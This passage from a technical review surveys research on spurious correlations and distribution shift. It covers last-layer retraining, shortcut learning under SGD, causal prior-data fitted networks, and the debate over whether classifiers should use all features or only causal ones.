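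They tried this on Waterbirds and three other data sets. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" correlate with contradiction. In CivilComments, the task is to judge whether an online comment is toxic, and toxicity correlates with mentions of demographic groups.

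| Data set | Worst-group accuracy, before → after | Average accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

On Waterbirds, the result slightly exceeded the 91.4% achieved by Group DRO, a leading method that trains the whole network to reduce its worst-group loss and requires a group label for every training image. The average in the last column weights each group by its share of the training data, so it measures how accurate the classifier would be if the mix of groups did not change. This average fell on all four data sets, by up to about five percentage points.

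A simple calculation shows where the gain and the loss come from. Suppose a network has only two final features. One depends on the bird's shape and indicates the correct label in 90% of cases. The other depends on the background and indicates the correct label in 95%. If the labels are equally common and the features' errors are independent, the best classifier adds their log odds, which are ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 for the shape and ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 for the background. The classifier therefore follows the background whenever the two features disagree. It is right in 95% of training cases but in none of the cases where the background indicates the wrong label.

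In balanced data, the background indicates the correct label half the time, so its weight is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. A classifier refitted to this data uses only the shape and is right 90% of the time in every group. In real photographs, the evidence from the bird varies in strength, and a clear view of a duck can outweigh a forest background, which is why the original network was right on most mismatched images.

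In this example, relying on the background gives the lowest possible error as long as the pasting rule stays the same, so it is not a failure of training. Training on more images made by the same rule would not change the weights.

Retraining the last layer worked less well on a broader bias, the tendency of networks trained on ImageNet to classify by texture where people go by shape. When texture and shape conflicted, a ResNet-50 followed the shape in only 21.4% of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on images whose textures had been scrambled, which raised this to 34.0% but cut accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%. By comparison, a network trained entirely on the scrambled images followed the shape in 81.4% of cases.

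### Sufficient features in a new environment

Waterbirds has one spurious feature, which the researchers chose. In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) asked the same question about whole environments, using benchmarks in which a classifier learns from several environments and is then tested in another. When it performs poorly there, either its features are inadequate or its last layer combines adequate features wrongly.

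To find out which, they trained a network by ERM on the training environments, froze its features, and fitted a new last layer with additional labelled data from the test environment. They called this "cheating" because a developer would not normally have such data. This classifier beat the best existing methods by 10 to 15%. It usually came close to a network trained in full on all the environments, but fell about 5% short in a few environments.

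The same trick did not work well with features from the network before it was trained on the benchmark. ERM on the training environments must therefore have produced much of the useful information, which is also evidence against attributing all of it to ImageNet. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that ERM may already learn good enough features, and that the bottleneck is finding a robust way to combine them. They add that sufficient features need not correspond to anything meaningful, such as the shape of an object.

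The experiment shows that good weights exist for the new environment, but finding them required labelled data from that environment. After an abrupt change, a developer may need relatively few new labels, because only the last layer has to be refitted. Nobody has those labels before the change. The researchers' own method is designed to work without them by rescaling the features of each training environment to a common mean and spread. It did at least as well as earlier methods, but it assumes that environments differ mainly in ways that this rescaling can undo.

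### What later work confirms and limits

In some early results, retraining a network's last layer improved worst-group accuracy even though the held-out data used for retraining apparently had the same imbalance as the training set. Researchers called this a "free lunch". To find the cause, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the ratio of minority to majority cases from 0.05 to 1 in both the original training data and the held-out data. Retraining produced significant gains only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the retrained network's worst-group accuracy closely tracked that of a network trained by empirical risk minimization (ERM) on data with the same balance.

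The earlier gains had come from hidden balancing. In Waterbirds, for example, the held-out images are better balanced than the training images. Another method gives extra weight to cases that the original network gets wrong, which tend to be the mismatched ones. Hill and colleagues still regard last-layer retraining as effective, since a small amount of better-balanced data can replace a balanced training set. But the new data, or the way developers weight them, must contain the information that the correlation is unreliable. If every recorded waterbird is on water, neither balancing the sample nor giving errors extra weight can supply that information.

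Two further studies qualify the claim about representation. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) fitted linear classifiers to earlier layers of trained networks as well as to the final features. With plenty of labelled data from the new distribution, the best earlier layer of a ResNet beat the final features by 16.8 percentage points on coloured digits and by 1.6 to 6.3 points on three other data sets. For vision transformers, a newer type of image network, the difference was between −0.2 and 1.3 points. Earlier layers often did better even when the classifier was trained only on the original data, though Uselis and Oh still used data from the new distribution to choose the layer.

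These results suggest that later layers discard some of the useful information. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured this more directly. They trained pairs of networks side by side, one on clean images and one in which some blocks of layers learned from images with a shortcut, such as a digit in the corner that matched the label. No single block accounted for the loss of accuracy. Early layers mainly picked up the spurious feature, while deeper layers mainly lost core features that they would have kept with clean training. The pattern also varied between data sets and types of network, so the researchers doubt that one repair will work for all of them.

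A network may therefore represent the core feature well in one layer and poorly in another. The 2022 experiments showed that enough of the feature often remains at the end of the network to correct for a known shortcut, but not that training preserves everything useful for changes nobody anticipated.

### Why training favours the shortcut

In the calculation with shape and background, the classifier relied on the background because it was the better predictor. Better prediction cannot explain the result on Dominoes, where the bottom half of the image determines the label perfectly and the network still relies more on the digit. Training itself must favour the easier feature in this case.

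LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that this can happen in a simple case. Each input is a long list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). This rule is always correct, but neither number alone helps predict the label. The third number, the shortcut, equals the label in all but a fraction λ of cases. The remaining numbers are noise.

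A small network learns from a stream of such cases by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a new batch. The shortcut is useful from the first step, so its weights grow exponentially, while the weights for XOR grow more slowly. Once the network uses the shortcut to classify most cases correctly and confidently, those cases add almost nothing to the loss, which leaves little gradient for learning XOR.

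The theorem applies when λ shrinks towards zero faster than 1/log(d). In that case, when the network has trained on as much data as it would need to learn XOR without a shortcut, its accuracy tends to 100% on cases where the shortcut agrees with the label and to 0% on cases where it disagrees. When the fraction of disagreeing cases stays constant instead, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR too, without forgetting the shortcut. This fits the Dominoes results, in which only a perfect correlation prevented the network from representing a complex core feature.

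The last layer can add its own bias. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual ways of fitting it favour features with a large spread. If one feature has five times the spread of another, it needs only a fifth of the weight to have the same effect on the prediction. Training penalises squared weights, either explicitly or as a side effect of gradient descent, so the larger feature incurs only a twenty-fifth of the penalty.

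Their remedy is whitening, which transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It requires no knowledge of the shortcut and no group labels. In a simulation with 1,000 cases, a spurious feature had five times the scale of the core feature and agreed with the label 90% of the time. Whitening brought worst-group accuracy close to 100% as long as there were fewer noise features than cases. The researchers also report improvements on the standard benchmarks.

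Whitening removes the advantage of scale, but a spurious feature that predicts well keeps some of its weight. Holstege and colleagues derive a formula for the weights in large samples with more noise features than cases. At the low noise level of their simulation, the core feature gets a weight of 0.97 and the spurious one 0.02, before the difference in scale is applied. If the noise in both features has a variance of 1 instead of 0.01, the weights become 0.40 and 0.24. The less reliably a network can detect the core feature, the more it gains from using the spurious one, however the features are scaled.

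### Learning to experiment from records of experiments

The evidence so far concerns features that remain useful after a change. Some researchers make the more ambitious claim that a system trained only to predict or imitate can learn how to discover causes. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, using an artificial system of five variables, A to E, connected by a new random causal graph in every episode. An agent could first intervene five times, each time setting a variable to a high or low value and observing the result. It then had to choose the intervention that would raise a given variable the most.

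The agent learned only by imitating recordings of an expert program that intervened on each variable in turn, worked out the graph and then chose the best action. The recordings covered 1,277 graph structures, and D did not influence E, even indirectly, in any of them. The agent then acted for itself in systems where D was the strongest influence on E.

The agent earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices were also closer to the expert's than to those of simpler strategies, such as picking the variable most correlated with the target. The agent thus used a causal link that was absent from all its training data. It still earned over 75% of the best possible reward when trained on linear systems and tested on nonlinear ones.

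This ability depended on varied training and on the opportunity to experiment during the test. The agent generalised less well with 428 training structures and did poorly with 195. When the researchers let it only watch the new system before acting, its performance fell sharply. The hierarchy theorem would lead us to expect this drop, since the agent had learned a procedure for finding causes and still needed second-level data to apply it. An ordinary classifier, which receives cases and returns labels, cannot run such experiments after a change.

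Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. It played a game in which an object's colour, shape or texture secretly determined the reward. The model could change one property of an object at a time and see whether choosing that object brought a reward. Its prompt contained four example games, in which only two of the three properties ever mattered. The model could then find and use the third, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had selected the best of ten candidate prompts for each condition, so the result shows what the model could do under favourable conditions.

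Explanations can also resolve ambiguities that observations leave open, as assumptions do in a causal model. In another experiment, the rewarded object always had a unique colour, shape and texture, so agents could not tell from the rewards which property mattered. Some agents also learned to predict explanations that mentioned one property, such as shape. When a later test separated the properties, these agents chose objects by the property their explanations had mentioned.

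Language models train on text that includes reports of trials and accounts of people finding the fault in a program by changing one thing at a time. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the results of an experiment do not become observational data when someone merely reads about them. They think explanations in the text may provide the reference to the outside world that Pearl found missing in deep learning.

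### Causal parrots

An obvious reply is that a model trained on such text only repeats what it has read. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) develops this reply into a theory. It describes a "meta" causal model, whose variables encode causal facts about other causal models. For the barometer, one such variable might be whether a text states that falling pressure causes both low readings and storms. A language model can learn that this statement tends to follow questions about barometers, which is an ordinary correlation between words. It will then answer the causal question correctly without inferring anything about the weather. The paper conjectures that this explains language models' successes on causal questions, and concludes that the models cannot be causal. In its own tests, the models of the time were poor even at repeating causal facts.

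The five-variable experiment counts against the strongest form of this view, because no recording contained the link from D to E for the agent to repeat. It does not show how often large language models go beyond repetition, since the agent was a small network trained on thorough, expertly designed experiments, and most text is less orderly.

A language model that only repeats what it has read can still be useful. A table of barometer readings and storms cannot show whether tampering with a barometer affects the weather, but a developer could get that fact from a model that has read it. Repetition is less useful after an abrupt change, when the relevant mechanism may be too new for anyone to have described it.

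A language model might answer a question by repeating a textbook instead of inferring the answer, so researchers also ask what would happen under altered conditions. They still find weaknesses. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) describes a breakdown of counterfactual reasoning in language models. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) divides the task into recognising that a question changes the conditions and then reasoning consistently under the new ones. It attributes failures to training data that show only what happened under the actual conditions.

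This diagnosis is plausible for premises that contradict nearly everything in the training text, but it does not account for the experiments described in that text. Failures on counterfactual questions, which belong to Pearl's third level, also do not show whether a model can answer second-level questions about a replaced mechanism.

### Networks trained on simulated causal systems

Researchers can train a network specifically for causal reasoning rather than rely on it to learn this from text. They write a simulator that generates random causal models. For each model, the simulator produces a table of passive observations and the true effects of some interventions. The network learns to predict the effects from the table. After training on many simulated systems, it can estimate effects from a table of real observations without further training. Such a system is called a prior-data fitted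 network because the simulator encodes prior beliefs about which causal models are likely.

The hierarchy theorem still applies to these networks. *FADO* (2026) presents one such network and analyses what it learns when trained to minimise squared error. If the observations identify the causal effect, the network's estimate converges to that effect as the data grow. If several causal models fit the observations equally well, the network returns an average of the effects they imply, weighted by how likely the simulator was to generate each model.

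The earlier models A and B share a joint distribution, but their probabilities under intervention were 0.9 and 0.5. A network whose simulator produced both models equally often would output 0.7, however many observations it received. If the simulator produced model A four times as often, the output would be 0.82. The simulator therefore supplies the causal assumptions, as the causal graph does for Pearl. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) finds that existing networks of this kind differ mainly in the causal structures that their simulators assume. Users may not notice this dependence, and *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) criticises existing networks for giving no warning when the observations cannot identify an effect.

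Such networks may predict less accurately on systems unlike those in the simulator. Thumm and Chen (2026), in *Interventional Time Series Priors for Causal Foundation Models*, trained a small network on 100,000 simulated systems that evolve over time, each with three to ten variables. On 1,000 new systems from the same simulator, the correlation between predicted and true effect sizes was 0.82. On systems that were larger, more densely connected and more strongly nonlinear than usual, it fell to 0.60, and the share of effects whose direction the network predicted correctly fell from 70.4% to 62.7%. Yet these systems were not very different from the training data, which included systems with the same numbers of variables and time lags.

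Even the higher figure is weak evidence of causal understanding. The researchers also fitted a standard autoregression, which predicts each variable from past values, separately to each system. It also reached 0.82 and got the direction right in 93.7% of cases. The network was more accurate than the autoregression on only 45% of the 157 test questions about variables that the intervention could not affect. In one example that favours the network, two variables were correlated without either affecting the other, and the network correctly predicted almost no effect while the autoregression predicted a large one.

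Thumm and Chen present their network as a proof of concept, and a larger one may do better. Their training data include some changes of mechanism, since 15% of the simulated systems switch back and forth between two or three causal models. The simulator does not generate one-time structural breaks, so the test does not measure how the network would respond to a sudden, permanent change.

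## The case for using every predictive feature

A more empirical group would keep the spurious features that the causal school wants to leave out. Dropping one lowers accuracy immediately, whereas the change that would have made it harmful may never happen or may be too small to matter. If most real changes are small, the classifier that is most accurate on familiar data should usually be the most accurate on unfamiliar data too, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line.

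The main evidence comes from *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024), which compares classifiers that use every recorded feature with classifiers that use only likely causes.

### Sorting the features of sixteen tasks

Nastl and Hardt used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Every column in the data tables has a plain meaning, such as age or occupation, so people can judge whether a feature is likely to influence the label. Each task has a natural division into environments. In the income task, for example, the classifiers train on data from other parts of the United States and then classify data from New England. In the poverty task, they train on US citizens and then classify non-citizens.

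Nastl and Hardt sorted the features of each task using published research, government sources and the advice of a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly influences the label and the reverse influence is hard to argue for. A wider selection, "arguably causal", adds features that plausibly influence the label, even if the label may also influence them. The remaining features are clearly anti-causal or fit none of these groups.

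The diabetes task has 25 features, and its environments are racial groups:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Causal (4) | Education, sex, marital status, having smoked at least 100 cigarettes |
| Arguably causal (13 more) | Body mass index, income, diet, alcohol, exercise, current smoking, mental health, visits to the doctor and similar |
| Anti-causal (6) | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, stroke, recent cholesterol test, health insurance |
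| Other (2) | State, survey year |

Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also make patients gain weight, so body mass index is only arguably causal. Health insurance counts as anti-causal because the cost of treatment gives patients a reason to buy it.

For each task, Nastl and Hardt trained classifiers on the causal features, on the wider selection and on all features. They used 12 learning methods in half of the tasks and 23 in the other half, which had enough training environments for more specialised methods. With 50 settings per method, they trained 42,000 models. They chose among the settings using only data from the training environments, as a developer would have to, and then measured accuracy in both the training environments and the new one.

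### All features against causal features

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All features gave the highest accuracy in and out of distribution, within error bars | 16 of 16 |
| The wider selection did better than the causal features alone, within error bars | 16 of 16 |
| Classifiers with only the causal features often did little more than predict the majority label | 7 of 16 |
| All features lost significantly less accuracy in the new environment than causal features did | 7 of 16 |
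| Adding anti-causal features to the causal selections improved out-of-distribution accuracy | 5 of 5 |

"Within error bars" means that some differences were too small to be sure of, but no causal selection of features clearly beat the full set in out-of-distribution accuracy. Compared with always predicting the majority label, using all features raised that accuracy by roughly 20 percentage points in the income task but only about one point in the diabetes task.

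The comparison with the strictly causal features is somewhat lopsided, because so few features meet the strict definition. In the task of predicting which intensive-care patients die in hospital, only five of 7,491 do. The classifier that used those five lost less accuracy in the new environment than the one that used every feature, but only because it had learned almost nothing and predicted the majority label for every patient.

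The wider selection is a fairer comparison, and its results were much closer to those of the full set. In 15 of the 16 tasks, its loss of accuracy in the new environment was indistinguishable from the full set's. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on eight of the tasks, averaging over random settings instead of choosing the best. With XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, average out-of-distribution accuracy was 69.9% for the causal features, 76.7% for the wider selection and 77.0% for all features. With a simple neural network, the wider selection was slightly more accurate than the full set (73.8% against 73.3%). Most of the gain from using all features therefore comes from keeping probable causes that a strict selection would discard.

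The anti-causal features provide more direct evidence that features which are not causes can help. Classifiers that used only these features did no better than predicting the majority label in the training environments, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding the anti-causal features to the causal features, or to the wider selection, improved out-of-distribution accuracy in all five tasks. This is possible because a weak feature can matter when combined with others. If a past stroke raises a person's chance of having diabetes from 10% to 20%, it doesn't change the predicted label, but a similar rise in the odds could change it for someone whose weight and income already put the chance near 50%.

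Nastl and Hardt also removed features one at a time to see which non-causal ones mattered. Accuracy in the new environment dropped noticeably when they removed marital status from the income task, opinions on issues such as abortion and gun control from the voting task, or the hospital's identity from the sepsis task.

They trained another 468,000 models, mostly to check the main result. Moving single features in or out of the causal selections did not change the conclusion. For 14 tasks, they also drew 500 random subsets of the features, and in 13 of them no subset clearly beat the full set. This result is reassuring, but the search was far from exhaustive, since the 23 features of the income task alone have about eight million subsets.

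Automated causal methods did no better than the experts' selections. Three algorithms designed to discover causes from data found any in only 1 of 6, 4 of 14 and 1 of 14 tasks respectively, and one of them listed recent work as a cause of unemployment. Training methods with a causal motivation, such as invariant risk minimisation, never outperformed ordinary models trained on the wider selection of features in the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could use them.

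The one exception to the main result came from ASSISTments, an online tutoring tool. The task is to predict whether a student will solve a problem on the first attempt, and the new environment is a set of schools that are not in the training data. Some random subsets of the features beat the full set, and all of those subsets lacked the skill that the problem tests, such as rounding. Even the causal selection beat the full set once Nastl and Hardt removed the skill from it.

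This result does not support causal selection, because the skill is one of the clearest causes in the study. Nastl and Hardt do not explain the result, but they note that the mix of skills differs considerably between the training schools and the new ones. A classifier may have learned little about skills that were rare in its training data, in which case the skill would predict poorly in the new schools even though it is a cause.

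### Why features that are not causes can help

In theory, causal selection guarantees the lowest worst-case error only if the data include the relevant causes of the label. The diabetes data don't meet this condition, because none of the 25 features records a person's age, and diabetes becomes much more common as people get older. High blood pressure and strokes also become more common with age, so these features partly indicate a person's age, in addition to reflecting any effect that diabetes has on them. A developer who drops them for being anti-causal loses information about a cause of diabetes.

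A small model shows how much this can matter. Let Y = C + H, where C is a recorded cause and H an unrecorded one. Let T = H + M be a feature that reflects H but is neither a cause nor an effect of Y. In the training environment, C, H and M are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The best predictor of Y is C when only C is used, and C + T/2 when both features are used. The table gives the mean squared error of each predictor in the training environment and after several changes.

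| Environment | Error using C alone | Error using C and T |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 | 0.5 |
| H rises by 2 on average | 5 | 1.5 |
| H rises by 2 and T loses its link to H (T = M) | 5 | 5.25 |
| H rises by 2 and the link reverses (T = −H + M) | 5 | 11.5 |

When the unrecorded cause shifts, the causal predictor cannot detect the change, but T reflects part of it. The predictor that uses T is therefore more robust as well as more accurate. Using T does little harm if T merely stops working, and does serious harm only if its link to H reverses.

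Reddy and colleagues similarly explain why using all features works well. In their account, environments differ mainly in the distribution of hidden confounders. For example, a US state's economic policy may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. They prove that including features that carry information about such a confounder makes the relationship between features and label vary less between environments. In simulations, adding more of these features also reduced the error.

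Some effects of the label are also stable, like the symptom T in the earlier discussion of worst-case error. If diabetes damages blood vessels in the same way in every racial group, vascular disease is useful evidence of diabetes in all of them.

Finally, even an unstable feature helps as long as it does not change too much, as the earlier example with one cause and one unstable symptom showed. Nastl and Hardt report a similar pattern in artificial data. They shifted one part of a causal model at a time, by steadily larger amounts, and found that using all features gave the best accuracy except when a strong shift affected only the anti-causal features. In that case, using only the causal features was more accurate.

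### When the best classifier stays the best

Nastl and Hardt also observe that, in theory, if all environments are "positive reweightings of one another", the classifier with the lowest possible error in one environment also has the lowest possible error in every other. Reweighting makes some kinds of case more common and others rarer without adding or eliminating any kind. They suggest that standard methods often come close to the lowest possible error on tabular data with few features. A developer could then simply aim for the best classifier on all available features.

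The observation is correct if the weight of a case depends only on its features. Write w(x) for the weight and P′ for the new distribution:

P′(x, y) = w(x) × P(x, y)

For a given x, both labels get the same weight, so P′(y | x) = P(y | x) and the more probable label stays the same. This is covariate shift, and it gives a clear reason to use all features. Any rule based on a subset of the features is also a rule based on the full set, so it cannot have a lower error than the best rule on the full set.

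If the weight can depend on the label, the observation does not always hold. In the earlier flu example, 90% of people with flu and 5% of others have fever, and 1% of patients have flu in summer and 10% in winter. Winter is a positive reweighting of summer that gives each flu case a weight of 10 and every other case a weight of about 0.91.

| Rule | Error in summer | Error in winter |
|---|---|---|
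| Never predict flu | 1% | 10% |
| Predict flu if the patient has a fever | 5.05% | 5.5% |

Never predicting flu is the best rule in summer, but in winter it makes almost twice as many errors as the other rule. If the weights may depend on both features and label, any two distributions in which the same cases are possible are positive reweightings of each other. The observation therefore requires that the weights depend on the features alone, or at least that the more probable label never changes.

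Real tables often violate that restriction because missing variables and hidden confounders change P(Y | X), according to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024). Reddy and colleagues tried to measure such changes by estimating how much information the environment adds about the label once the features are known. Their estimates are about 2 in seven of the eight tasks, which cannot be right because a binary label holds at most one bit of information, so the size of these changes in Nastl and Hardt's tasks remains uncertain. If such changes are common, the reweighting argument cannot explain the advantage of using all features, and missing causes are the more likely explanation.

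### The reply from causal researchers

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) argue that Nastl and Hardt's study did not really test causal theory. They looked at the study's measurements of concept shift for individual features in three tasks where the full set of features had its largest advantage: income, public health insurance and voting. Many of the largest shifts occurred in features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal or arguably causal. These included birthplace and race in the income task, and age and difficulties with vision or thinking in the insurance task. Many non-causal features hardly shifted.

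Since causal mechanisms should stay the same across environments, Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the labels were wrong or that unmeasured confounders distorted the relationships. But the measured relationship between a single feature and the outcome can also change when the mechanism does not. Suppose an illness requires both a certain gene and exposure to a chemical. If exposure becomes more common, so does the illness among carriers of the gene, although the gene and the chemical cause it as before. Similarly, birthplace could predict income differently in New England because people born in the same country do different jobs there.

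Machlanski and colleagues also object that Nastl and Hardt did not check whether the causal features were stable before using them. That check is possible only across training environments, and it would select features for their stability, whether or not they are causes.

To show when causal features win, the reply includes a simulation based on the equation

y = a × x + s × (b · r) + noise

where x is the "causal" feature and r a list of "non-causal" ones. During training s = 1. If s stays at 1, a linear model that uses all features does better than one that uses x alone. If s changes to −1, the ranking reverses.

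The equation does not fit those names because it makes y depend on r in the same way as on x. So r consists of causes of y, and flipping s changes the mechanism that produces the label. A version with a single r, a = b = 1, and independent variables of variance 1 shows this. The table gives each model's mean squared error.

| Change after training | x alone | r alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 1 |
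| The effect of r changes sign | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| The effect of x changes sign | 6 | 2 | 5 |

If x changes instead, the same simulation favours dropping the "causal" feature. The simulation therefore compares stable features with unstable ones, and causation plays no part in the result. Machlanski and colleagues' conclusion does hold for genuine symptoms, as shown by the earlier example in which a symptom's link to the label reversed.

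The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Machlanski and colleagues accept that non-causal features can be stable, that a badly measured cause may be less useful than a clear symptom, and that causal features may help only when the shift is large. Nastl and Hardt say their findings contradict only the idea that ordinary tabular data meet the theory's assumptions, not the theory itself. They say the burden of proof is on proponents of causal methods, who should supply real data sets on which those methods succeed.

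### Causes with local effects

Both the theory and the reply assume that a complete set of correctly identified causes would have a stable relationship with the label. Nastl and Hardt also doubt this, citing the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright, who argued that causal regularities often hold in fewer settings than people think. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California. Nastl and Hardt add that social scientists generally see no reason to expect causal relationships to be universal.

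A causal modeller could answer that the two states must differ in some further cause, perhaps the supply of good teachers, and that a model including it would hold in both. That may be true, but a classifier cannot use a cause that is missing from its data. Given the features it has, the mechanism that produces the label has changed, and the minimax guarantee no longer covers a predictor that relies on causes. Class size would still mislead a classifier in California even though it is a cause of test scores in Tennessee.

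### Using causal knowledge without discarding features

Some newer methods use causal knowledge to guide a classifier without restricting it to causes. *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to feature engineering, which computes new features from the recorded ones, such as a ratio of two columns. CAFE first estimates a causal graph from the training data and sorts the features into direct causes, indirect causes and the rest. Three cooperating programs then learn by trial and error which features to transform and combine. They receive a reward when a new feature improves accuracy on held-out data. The reward is larger if the new feature derives from likely causes, but the remaining features stay available.

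The researchers tested CAFE on US census data, the source of four of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. They compared it with the original features and with GRFG, a similar system without causal guidance. The table shows F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases it finds.

| Task and change | Original features, before → after | GRFG, before → after | CAFE, before → after |
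|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Ohio | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.81 → 0.63 | 0.80 → 0.74 |
| Employment, California to Texas | 0.81 → 0.67 | 0.75 → 0.39 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 0.69 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.37 | 0.79 → 0.72 |

CAFE did best after every change. In the first two rows, it did slightly worse than the original features before the change, so the classifier with the best score on familiar data was not always the best afterward. GRFG did worse than the original features after all three changes, which suggests that searching for predictive combinations can make a classifier more fragile.

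These results do not contradict Nastl and Hardt's, because CAFE does not involve the choice they tested, between using only causes and using every feature. The results also do not establish that causal guidance produced the gain, because GRFG differs from CAFE in other ways too, and the experiments that replaced only the causal grouping measured performance on familiar data. CAFE's method for estimating the graph also assumes linear relationships and no hidden confounders. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for income or employment, so some of its "direct causes" may just be features with a strong and stable correlation with the outcome.

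*Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that explicitly selects features for stability. The method scores a set of features by its average error across the training environments plus a penalty for how much the error varies between them. Its reported out-of-distribution results are better than those of other selection methods, but beating other ways of discarding features does not show that developers should discard any.

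In data with a known causal structure, CAFE's lead over GRFG shrank from 4.3% with one true cause missing to 1.2% with three missing. The researchers then made small, medium and large changes to the mechanism that produces the label. CAFE kept its lead after the first two changes but lost it after the large one.

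## Whether data from many environments reveal stable relationships

Two machine-learning researchers, David Krueger and Robert Kirk, argued in 2022 that when a classifier fails because its training data came from too few environments, collecting data from more of them does not fix ERM. Even if the training data cover every possible environment, the rule that ERM selects still depends on the share of cases that comes from each. Krueger and Kirk were writing about training ever larger networks on ever more varied data, but their argument applies even to a classifier with a single feature. It adapts a remark in an earlier paper by Krueger and colleagues, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020).

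### Shorts and ice cream

Krueger and Kirk imagine a model that predicts whether someone will buy ice cream from whether that person is wearing shorts. Sunshine encourages both, but the model has no record of the weather. Suppose that on days when people wear shorts, ice cream sells with probability 0.9 in sun and 0.1 without it. (Krueger and Kirk use 0.9 and 0.25.) In town A, 80% of these days are sunny, and in town B only 20% are. The true rates on shorts days are therefore:

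- Town A: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
- Town B: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

If the training data contain equally many shorts days from each town, ERM learns the average, 0.50, which is off by 0.24 in both places. Adding a million more days in the same proportions would not change this estimate. If four-fifths of the days came from town A, the estimate would be 0.64, which is closer to the truth in A and further from it in B. These errors occur even though the data cover both towns.

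P(Y | X) differs between the two towns, although the sun affects ice cream sales in the same way in both. If the data included the weather, ERM could learn 0.9 and 0.1, which hold in any town. If the data included the town instead, ERM could learn 0.74 and 0.26, but these figures give no information about a third town. The argument is therefore about missing information, as Krueger and Kirk accept. They expect large collections of text and images to lack many such variables.

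They worry most about models that guide actions. A model that has learned to associate shorts with ice cream may forecast sales fairly well, but a shopkeeper who gives away shorts because of that association will not sell more ice cream.

### Four cruxes and the replies

Krueger and Kirk name four questions on which the dispute turns:

1. Do the training data contain spurious correlations?
2. Will large-scale training by ERM pick them up?
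3. When people use such models to act in the world, will conditions change too suddenly for continued training to keep up?
4. Can fine-tuning, a shorter second round of training on more specific data, correct the spurious correlations that a model has already absorbed?

They expected the answers to the first three questions to be yes, at least to some extent, and considered the fourth the most important and the most uncertain.

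Most of the replies from readers concerned the second and fourth questions. One reply was that language models train on many explanations of causes, including those of the tides and of statistical confounding, so a model could learn from them which correlations are unreliable. Krueger and Kirk found this plausible but doubted that the ability would be robust. Another reader argued that a network that has to account for shorts, ice cream and sunshine together will compress the data better by representing the sun's role once than by storing a separate link between shorts and ice cream. This is speculative, and it can work only if the data contain traces of the sun.

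On the fourth question, one reader cited last-layer retraining as evidence that networks have already learned the features they need. Another asked why fine-tuning would not correct a model that relies on spurious correlations. Krueger and Kirk replied that if fine-tuning is just more empirical risk minimization on new data, it may replace the old spurious correlations with new ones.

*OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, a comment on their argument, objects that a deep network can discover variables nobody recorded, such as a common cause of shorts, sunscreen and ice cream. Krueger and Kirk reply that a network with fixed training data cannot identify the right hidden variables without environment labels or data from interventions.

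For forecasting, the objection is partly right. If the data include sunscreen sales, ERM can use shorts and sunscreen together to estimate whether the sun is out, and its forecasts will improve in any town, whether or not the town is named. How much they improve depends on how clearly the recorded features indicate the hidden cause. The reply is stronger for the shopkeeper, who needs to know that handing out sunscreen would not help either.

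### Testing every set of features

Environment labels make it possible to compare environments instead of pooling them. Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of invariant risk minimisation, argued for this in a talk that MIT Technology Review summarised, saying that merging data from different times, places and experimental conditions discards the context that would expose spurious correlations. *Invariant Risk Minimization* gives the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose makers shuffled the work of different writers so that the training and test sets would look alike. The shuffling hid which features of a digit vary from writer to writer.

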